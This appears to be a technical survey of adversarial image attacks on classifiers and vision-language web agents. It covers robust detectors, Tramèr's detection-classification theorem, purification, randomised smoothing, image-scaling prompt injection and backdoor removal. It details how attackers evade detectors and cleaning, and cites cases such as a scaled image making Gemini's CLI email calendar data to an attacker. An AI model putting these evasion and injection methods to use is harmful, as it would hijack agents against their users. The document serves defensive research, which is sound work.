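Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a detector to resist adaptive attacks. The detector, called the verifier, is a copy of the classifier and learns to give the correct label to images designed to fool both networks. It flags an image if it gives a low probability to the classifier's label.

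The table shows how many successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms. The last two columns give detection rates at 1% false alarms. One attack could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps, and the other had an L2 limit of 765 steps. The verifier had trained only on attacks with a limit on each colour value.

| Pictures | L-infinity attacks that got past | L2 attacks that got past | L-infinity attacks caught at 1% | L2 attacks caught at 1% |
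|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 22% | 1.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% | 25% | 1.6% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% | 29% | 47% |

The verifier trained on adaptive attacks is a real improvement. When attackers directly targeted four older types of detector, 97% to 100% of attacks got past them. On CIFAR-10, 99.8% also got past a version of the verifier that had not been trained on adaptive attacks. But more than half of the L-infinity attacks still got past the trained verifier, as did almost all of the L2 attacks on two of the three datasets.

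The verifier may have done poorly against L2 attacks partly because the attacks were large. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by up to 8 steps gives an L2 size of at most 443, well below the 765 that the L2 attacker could use. STL-10 pictures are normally 96 by 96 pixels, which raises the maximum from 443 to 1,330. The L2 attacker therefore had the tighter limit on STL-10, and the verifier did better there.

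### What evasion costs the attacker

Even when a detector fails to stop adaptive attacks, it may force the attacker to make larger changes, accept a lower success rate or send more queries. Carlini and Wagner measured how much larger the changes had to be. They reported L2 sizes on a scale where the full pixel range is 1 rather than 255.

| What the detector used | Pictures | L2 size without the detector | L2 size when evading it |
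|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "attacked" label in the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A separate network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How typical the classifier's inner activity was | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the classifier | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the classifier | Photographs | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

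On images of digits, an attacker had to make the changes nearly twice as large to evade the two most effective detectors, and people could begin to notice them. On photographs, randomly switching off parts of the classifier forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but they remained invisible. Bonnet and colleagues' steganographic placement of changes nearly tripled their size without making them visible or less effective against the classifier.

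Attackers who don't have the detector's weights must change the image somewhat more to evade it reliably. Carlini and Wagner used different training images to train a substitute for the detector that reads the classifier's inner layers, then attacked the substitute. On images of digits, 84% of the attacks also worked on the real detector. Making the changes 28% larger raised this to 98%.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) acknowledges a similar trade-off for a detector that measures how sharply an image varies from pixel to pixel. An attacker can bring this measure close to its value for a clean image, but has to accept a lower success rate or a higher pixel limit. The paper doesn't measure the size of either change. In illusory attacks on simulated machines, attackers who stayed hidden gave up anywhere from very little to most of the damage they could otherwise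 do.

These costs come mostly from attacks on classifiers. Evasion could cost more when the attack has to make an agent write an exact program.

Running several different detectors can also make an attack harder. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images. Perturbations computed against one detector worked mainly on others with a similar architecture, and each attack had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one other detector. An attacker who knows only some of the detectors could therefore still get caught, but one who has them all can search for a perturbation that fools all of them. Each extra detector also gives the defender more false alarms.

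An attacker who can't copy the system has to experiment on the real one. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) points out that queries which set off an alarm cost far more than others, because a website may close the account that sent them. The total cost is

(all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Suppose an attack takes 1,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each, and half of them set off alarms. If the site closes an account after 10 alarms and a new account costs $1, the queries cost $1 and the replacement accounts cost $50. The paper found that existing attacks did not account for this difference in cost and made many queries that set off alarms.

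Attackers can avoid most of this difficulty by tuning their attacks on a different system. Zhang and colleagues tuned pop-ups on one agent and then used them unchanged on two others with the same defences, where the pop-ups succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on average. If anyone can download the screener, an attacker can run it privately and set off as many alarms as necessary.

### Why a robust detector would be surprising

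Many detectors have failed, though this doesn't prove that the next one will. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector which withstands every small change would also make it possible to build a classifier that labels attacked images correctly, a problem that remains unsolved after years of work.

In this theorem, the detector and classifier form one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust for a clean picture x at distance e if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within distance e of x. The distance can be L2, L-infinity or any other measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two pictures is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

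Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects anything. The classifier first runs the detector on a picture z, which someone may have attacked. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all pictures within distance e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

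Suppose the system is robust for x at distance e, and an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to produce z.

1. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z lies within e of x.
2. If the detector rejects z, the search always finds an acceptable picture, because x itself lies within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x.
3. The search may find some other picture instead, which we can call w. The distance from x to z is at most e/2, and so is the distance from z to w. By the triangle inequality, w lies within e of x.
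4. The detector accepted w, so its label for w must be correct.

The new classifier therefore labels z correctly in every case. This holds for every picture on which the original system withstands changes of size e, so the new classifier withstands changes of size e/2 on at least that many pictures.

For example, suppose a single pixel has a clean value of 100 and e is 8. An attacker changes the pixel to 104, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches the values from 100 to 108. All of them lie within 8 of the clean value, so any value that the detector accepts has the correct label.

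Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender can transmit only 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something else and knows there was an error. If noise flips only one, the receiver can also correct it. For example, 010 is closer to 000 than to 111, so the receiver reads it as 000. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

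The converse of Tramèr's theorem also holds. Given a classifier robust at distance e/2, a defender can reject any picture that has another picture within e/2 of it that the classifier labels differently. Suppose this detector accepts a picture z that an attacker has moved by at most e from x. The midpoint between x and z lies within e/2 of both. The classifier must give the midpoint the same label as z, because the detector accepted z, and the same label as x, because the classifier is robust around x. The classifier therefore labels z correctly. Detection and classification are thus equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the change.

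### Checking published detectors

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One classifies 90% of pictures correctly despite any change of up to 4/255 per colour value. The other correctly labels or rejects attacked versions of 90% of pictures, for changes of up to 8/255. Researchers would have doubted the first claim, since the best comparable classifier reached about 79%. The second, more modest-sounding claim implies a classifier as good as the first, though a very slow one.

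Tramèr then checked 14 published detectors. For each, he added up the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. The result is the lowest robust accuracy consistent with the published figures. For 12 of the 14, it implied a classifier better than any that researchers had built. These are some of the results for L-infinity attacks:

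| Pictures | Largest change for the detector | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 of 255 | At least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10 of 255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26 of 255 | At least 7% | 5% |

The most likely explanation is that the detectors' tests were too weak. Most used only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they covered every possible attack. One team used adaptive attacks on digits, but allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could therefore turn one digit into another, so a high detection rate meant the attack had not been strong enough.

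Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theorem. The best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The 2026 verifier's result is plausible by the same check. On CIFAR-10, its false alarms and missed attacks, together with the classifier's errors, add up to about 70%, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. That is far below the 79% achieved at 4/255 by the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison.

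Published attacks on agents allow changes of 16 to 32 steps. A detector that withstood every change of up to 26 steps on most ImageNet photographs would imply a classifier that withstood changes of up to 13 steps. The best classifier in 2022 was right only 5% of the time against changes of that size. Classifiers may have improved since then, but such a detector would still be a remarkable achievement, which is discouraging for anyone screening an agent's images.

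### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr's theorem shows only that if a robust detector exists, so does a robust classifier. It doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. People recognise slightly altered pictures without trouble, so robust classifiers presumably can exist.

That classifier would usually be far too slow to run. With a limit of 4 steps, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture has up to nine possible settings, so there are up to 9^3,072 pictures to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Someone could therefore build a fast, robust detector without learning how to build a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that current methods would achieve this, because classifiers' robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

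The theorem also concerns the worst possible change within a fixed distance. A screener could miss that change and still stop most real attackers, who have limited time and may not know which screener they face.

Patches that can appear anywhere are another exception. Changing one small square turns a picture x into z, and changing a different square turns z into w. Since x and w differ in two squares, w is not a one-patch attack on x. The triangle inequality therefore fails, and so does the third step of the proof, which relies on it. If the defender knows where the patch will be, as with an advertising slot, they can measure the change inside that area, and the proof holds.

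Finally, the theorem assumes that each picture has one correct label, but an agent can often complete a task in many acceptable ways. This difference matters for more recent theory about computing power.

### When one attack fools every smaller defender

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; revised and given this title in October 2026) limits the attacker's computing power instead of the size of the change. The attacker can submit any input, and the defender can answer it, flag it or both. The paper measures each side's computing power by the size of the logic circuit it would need, roughly the number of elementary operations it performs.

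Suppose one side can perform about S operations and the other only about √S, such as a trillion against a million. For every classification task with two labels that a program of roughly the smaller size can learn, at least one of the following exists:

- An attack of size S that causes errors in every defender of size √S, while those defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones.
- A defence of size S that holds against every attacker of size √S. Each such attacker either causes few errors or submits inputs that the defence flags at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

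The proof treats the contest as a game, described by a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry is the chance that the defender answers correctly plus a measure of how well its flags distinguish the attacker's inputs from natural ones. The attacker tries to minimize this sum and the defender tries to maximize it.

Either side can benefit from choosing among strategies at random. Suppose attack A fools only the first of two defenders and attack B fools only the second. An attacker who picks between A and B at random, with equal probability, fools each defender half the time. John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value that one side can guarantee with the right mixture of strategies, whatever the other does. If the value to the defender is low, the attacker's mixture works on all the small defenders, and if it is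 high, the defender's mixture provides the defence.

The best mixture might involve an enormous number of programs, but a later result shows that choosing randomly among roughly √S of them is nearly as good. Each program has a size of about √S, so together they need about S operations, which explains the square.

Finally, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier and secretly tosses a coin. Depending on the result, they flag either the inputs the mixture would flag or those on which the mixture and the published classifier disagree. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two disagree, at least one is wrong.

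The guarantees can be weak. One version guarantees that either a successful attack or a defence exists. The attack makes every smaller defender wrong at least 10% of the time while shifting its flag rate by less than one percentage point. The defence keeps errors below 25% or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. That shift is one extra flag in 20,000 inputs, which would be useless for judging a single screenshot.

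Attacks of the first kind exist for some artificial tasks. In one, each natural input contains a bit (a 0 or a 1) in plain view and the same bit in encrypted form, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A program can learn this task by copying the visible bit. The attacker submits inputs whose visible bit is chosen at random. A defender who can't break the encryption can't tell these from natural inputs and gets half of them wrong. This attack requires secure public-key encryption, whereas the general result about classification needs no assumption about encryption.

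An earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), offered a rule of thumb that if a defence exists against an attacker who can perform T operations, the defender can build it with T² operations. In practice, T² could be impractically large. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. If an attacker used one for a single second, the rule would allow the defender 10^30 operations, which would take the same chip about 32 million years.

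The same paper proved that some simple tasks have defences even against attackers with unlimited computing power. These tasks have a limited VC dimension, meaning that the possible labelling rules cannot fit every pattern of labels on a large set of inputs. Large neural networks are so flexible that standard results of this kind provide little information about them.

### Computing after the image arrives

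Tasks such as writing text or choosing actions often have many valid answers. Two correct answers can differ, so a disagreement no longer reveals an error and the proof for classification no longer works. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task of this kind that has neither an attack that fools all smaller defenders nor a fixed defence when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. It is not known whether one of the two must exist when the gap is fully quadratic.

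The task uses a long calculation that can't be sped up much by running parts of it in parallel. Each question gives a point in the calculation and a short proof that someone has reached it. A valid answer is a point that is further along by at least the square root of the number of steps so far. For a question at step 10,000, any point from step 10,100 onwards is valid. Half the questions are encrypted, which hides how far along they are.

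Suppose the defender trains for a million steps and then publishes a fixed model. The model cannot contain points much beyond step one million. An attacker can start near the beginning, give the model a question, and use its answer as the next question. Because each answer moves further ahead than the last, about 2,000 rounds are enough to reach the model's limit. The attacker then submits a question on which the model fails, encrypted so that it looks like any other.

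A defender who can compute after seeing the question doesn't have this problem. They continue the calculation from the point given in the question. If that point is step one million, this takes about 1,000 more steps. If the question is encrypted, they can do this without decrypting it. The attacker can't submit a question from much later in the calculation, because reaching that point would take more steps than the attacker can run.

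A modest amount of work at the right time can therefore achieve what much more training cannot. The proof relies on strong cryptographic assumptions: that some calculations must run step by step, that short proofs can show how far such a calculation has gone, and that some encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. The result for a related task, in which training examples replace steps, also relies on proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact they prove.

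Extra computation has helped in some experiments with real models but not in others. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they used more computation on each question. Exceptions included attacks that shortened or diverted the reasoning. Gluch and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison of defences that do extra computation on each image. None of these defences did better than fixed ones against adaptive attackers, and all were slower. The extra steps in the constructed task directly produce a valid answer, but extra computation on a photograph may not, and an attacker may be able to predict its effect.

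The constructed tasks are also very different from real images. Nobody has shown which of the two possibilities holds for recognising photographs, let alone for operating a computer from screenshots. The theory assumes that both sides can draw examples from the same distribution of natural inputs, but a real screener constantly receives pictures from unfamiliar sources. It also assumes that the attacker controls the whole input, while someone attacking an agent may control only one picture on a page.

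It isn't clear whether the defender or the attacker has more computing power in practice. An AI company can spend far more on training a screener than most attackers could afford. But the screener may have only a second or two to judge each screenshot, while an attacker can work on a single image for days.

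## Can a defender remove an attack without detecting it?

A defender who can't tell attacked images from clean ones can still alter every image to try to destroy any hidden perturbation. Steganographers call someone who alters every message before delivering it an active warden, as opposed to a passive warden, who steps in only when a message looks suspicious. *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013) gives an example from the Second World War, when censors reworded soldiers' letters home to destroy any hidden message while keeping the meaning.

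An active warden cleans every image without first deciding whether it hides anything, so she doesn't need to know the hiding method and can't raise a false alarm. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) favours cleaning because detectors tend to miss methods they weren't trained on. But cleaning slightly degrades even the images with nothing hidden in them, while a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate leaves 95% of those images untouched.

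Perfect cleaning is unlikely, because a cleaner that removed the effect of every small perturbation would make an ordinary classifier robust. By Tramèr's theorem, building a robust classifier is about as hard as building a robust detector.

### Recompression, resizing and noise

*PixelSteganalysis* (2019) lists older ways to destroy hidden messages, such as overwriting the lowest bits of each pixel, adding noise and saving the picture again as a JPEG. JPEG compression stores each small block of a picture as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the fine ones most heavily, so a faint perturbation made of fine patterns may disappear.

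Han, Li and colleagues tested this kind of cleaning on web agents in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026). Their attack changes each colour value in one product picture or profile photo by up to 16 steps, so that the agent clicks the attacker's item. The defender cleaned every product picture on the page. The attacker had the model's weights but did not plan for the cleaning.

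| Cleaning | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| Random noise, up to 8 steps | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise, up to 16 steps | 45.7% | 58.5% |

(The first row shows 100% because the researchers used only tasks that the agent had completed on the clean page.)

The linear argument of Goodfellow and his co-authors suggests that weak noise does so little because its random changes mostly cancel out and can't offset a computed perturbation. Stronger noise probably disrupts the attack by impairing the model in general, which would explain why the agent also failed so many clean tasks.

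Cleaning did better against CrossMPI, the attack in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), which makes a model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on the models it was computed for. On one of those models, JPEG compression cut success to 13–21% across three image sets, and random resizing and padding cut it to 14–33%. The attacker had prepared for scaling, rotation, blur and noise, but not for JPEG. The paper doesn't report how the cleaning affected performance on clean images.

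Even a very small perturbation can partly survive JPEG compression. *PDA* (2026) tested vision-language models against white-box attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2 steps. Compression raised accuracy from 25% to 51% on one test and from 45% to 68% on another.

An attacker who expects JPEG compression can account for it when computing the attack. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack patch for models that control robots. Compression at quality 50 cut the patch's success rate to 2%. When the attacker planned for compression, the rate rose to 28.7%, still far below the rate without any defence.

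Attacks that redraw a picture, as MIRAGE does, may be harder to remove. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used an image generator to attack two robot models. Even under very heavy JPEG compression (quality 10), the robots still failed 90% and 100% of the time, compared with 23% and 14% on clean images.

### Purification with an image generator

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into a realistic picture. To purify an image, the defender adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the picture's details.

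*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, a method that chooses how much noise to add to each image. It adds noise in small steps and passes the image through an encoder, a network that summarises it as a list of numbers. Once two summaries in a row are nearly the same, DiffCAP stops adding noise and starts removing it. This takes about 1.1 seconds per image, half as long as DiffPure, an earlier method that always adds the same amount of noise.

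The table shows scores for one vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked (4 steps) | Attacked (4 steps), purified | Adaptive attack (8 steps), purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 115.5 | 120.4 | 3.1 | 116.9 | 114.9 |
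| Questions about photographs | 74.5 | 70.3 | 0 | 68.5 | 66.9 |
| Questions about text in photographs | 37.1 | 28.3 | 0 | 28.9 | 21.7 |

Purification almost eliminated the effect of the attacks on captions and ordinary questions, but on clean pictures it reduced the model's correct answers about text by about a quarter. A trainable form of JPEG compression preserved text better, scoring 34.6 on clean pictures, but it scored only 21.1 under the 4-step attack.

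In the adaptive attacks, the attacker approximated the purifier's effect on each pixel and averaged over its randomness. These attacks did little more damage than ordinary ones of the same size. However, Fu and colleagues designed both the defence and the adaptive attacks, and a better attack might succeed, as Carlini and Wagner's did against detectors. Most of the attacks were also designed only to make the model's answers worse. In a separate test against attacks that push a model towards a chosen caption, purification reduced the similarity to that caption almost to the level for clean images.

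### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and uses the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gives that answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, state the theorem, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the most common answer, where

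R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. The theorem holds because a small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it.

Suppose σ is half the full pixel range, or about 128 steps, and p is 99%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 297 steps. Bonnet and colleagues measured attacks with average L2 sizes of 84 to 286. An R of 297 covers attacks of those sizes, whatever the attacker knows about the defence.

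Attacks on agents can be much larger. Changing every colour value in a 300 by 300 picture by 16 steps gives an L2 size of about 8,300. To guarantee protection against this change at the same p, σ would have to be about 3,600 steps, or 14 times the full pixel range, which would leave nothing of the picture. Smoothing may still stop such an attack, but without a guarantee.

More noise also makes the model less accurate and lowers p, so the defender can't enlarge R indefinitely. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so if the model already misclassifies noisy copies of the clean image, smoothing preserves the mistake.

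The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 100 copies all give the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 93.3%, which reduces R in the example to about 191 steps. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the guaranteed radius with 100 copies was about half the radius with 10,000. On four A100 chips, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

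A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so Seferis and colleagues use a second model to group answers by meaning. With only two possible meanings, the guarantee still holds if the second model is wrong less than half the time. For an agent with a fixed list of actions, the actions could serve as the answers. The experiments measured whether altered images could make a model comply with harmful requests, but not how well it performed ordinary tasks under noise.

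SmoothVLM, a related defence, hides random parts of each copy of the image before taking a vote. It was the most effective defence in most of the CrossMPI tests, cutting the attack's success rate below 10% on every model and set of pictures. These tests didn't include an attacker who had planned for the voting.

### Why screens are harder to clean

An agent may need to read a price in small type and click a button a few pixels high. A dog is still recognizable after blurring, but a 3 in a price may look like an 8. A purifier could do worse by replacing the digit with a wrong one that looks sharp and plausible. This is an inference, but DiffCAP's losses on questions about text give it some support.

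Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested models that find a described button or icon in a screenshot. Shrinking the screenshots to about 200,000 pixels cut accuracy from 82% to 45% for one model, OS-Atlas, and from 87% to 70% for another, UGround. The smaller screenshots were no harder to attack. Attacks computed for them made UGround choose a tiny target area 23% of the time, up from 10% at high resolution. Blur and noise lowered accuracy on unattacked screenshots by at most about 5 percentage points.

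Some screen tasks depend more on layout than on fine detail. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), very heavy blur lowered a model's accuracy only from 22.0% to 16.7%, while replacing the screenshot with a blank canvas lowered it to 6.5%. But because the model was right only 22% of the time even without blur, these results are weak evidence of what a working agent can tolerate.

A defender who controls the browser can avoid some of the damage by cleaning only the pictures that strangers supplied, as Han and colleagues did, which leaves the page's own text and buttons untouched. Cleaning can still damage text inside a product picture, such as a size chart. Selective cleaning is harder on a desktop, where the agent may receive only a finished screenshot.

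Small random shifts of the image might be a defence that needs less computation, at least against patches as sensitive to position as AgentHijack's. The defender would have to correct the agent's click coordinates for each shift.

Han and colleagues also tried changing the labels the agent uses to refer to items on the page. Their attack makes the model output the label of the attacker's item, so they replaced the short labels with random six-character codes at every step. Attack success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but with the random codes the agent completed only 15.9% of tasks without an attack. Training models to use random codes might restore performance, though nobody knows whether the protection would last.

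### When resizing creates the attack

Preparing an image for a model can also create an attack. Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. Someone who controls the kept pixels, about 6% of the total, controls everything the model receives, while the rest make the full-size picture look harmless. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces such attacks to scaling methods that don't treat all pixels equally. One remedy it mentions is area scaling, which averages all 16 pixels in each block, so each contributes only a sixteenth of the result.

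Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) attacked several Google products and Genspark, another AI service, using images with written instructions that appeared only after the software shrank the picture. In Vertex AI Studio, the user still saw the full-size version while the model received the small one. *Chameleon* (2025) tuned such images using Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% without the tuning.

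Area scaling doesn't stop every attack that depends on size. Zhao, Ji and colleagues hid instructions in the coarse patterns of textured scenes such as foliage (*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, 2026). On average, four closed models missed the words at 512 by 512 pixels but read them at 64 by 64 in 58.8% of cases. This fell to 17.7% at 128 by 128 and 5.6% at 336 by 336, so the attack needs extreme shrinking. Two web agents took a relevant harmful action in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for ordinary generated images.

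In a separate test with an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence. Area scaling, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking left that rate between 67% and 69%. ScaleGuard worked better, but it detects attacks rather than removing them. It compares an image with nine smaller versions of itself and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the small ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker adapted once. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

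The more general remedy is to inspect exactly what the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if the system does shrink them, showing users the final image. An automatic screener should likewise run after the last resizing, compression or cleaning step, so that it can extract any text that shrinking has revealed. A preview won't help a person see an imperceptible perturbation, but the screener will at least be testing the same pixels the model receives.

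### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Theorists have proved that removal without detection is possible in the related problem of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that a dishonest developer builds into a model to control its answers to certain inputs later. Researchers showed in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who can't break standard cryptography. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) proved that a user can sometimes remove even these. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

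Suppose the right answer is a linear function of the input and a tampered model M is correct on at least five-sixths of all inputs. To find the answer for an input x, the user picks a random b, runs the model on x + b and x + 2b, and calculates

2 × M(x + b) − M(x + 2b)

If both answers are correct, the b terms cancel and leave the right answer for x. In arithmetic that wraps around a suitable number, as hours do on a clock, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any possible input, so the model answers both correctly at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the calculation and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the developer has corrupted the model's answer for x itself.

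Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to ordinary numbers and to cases where the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Randomised smoothing wouldn't be enough here, because a developer can corrupt the model's answers for every input near x.

The result concerns tampered models, whereas an attack image exploits weaknesses in an untampered one. The method also needs a known rule that links the right answer for one input to the right answers for random others, and nobody has such a rule for photographs or screenshots.

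### Limits on what the agent may do

A defender can also restrict what a redirected agent does, without judging the image. In one Trail of Bits attack, a picture made Google's Gemini command-line tool email the user's calendar data to the attacker. This worked because the settings approved every tool call automatically. Trail of Bits recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation for sensitive calls. Ordinary barriers such as logins also stop some attacks. In the full-task tests by Han and colleagues, 265 runs failed after the agent had chosen the attacker's item, 115 of them because a site required a login. But the agent completed the attacker's purchase, booking or hire in 86.9% of all runs. WebGuard, which assesses the risk of each action before the agent takes it, left the attack's success at 91.9%, probably because buying the attacker's product looks just like buying the right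 one. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar theft, but a user who had asked for a purchase would have to notice that the agent had picked the wrong item.
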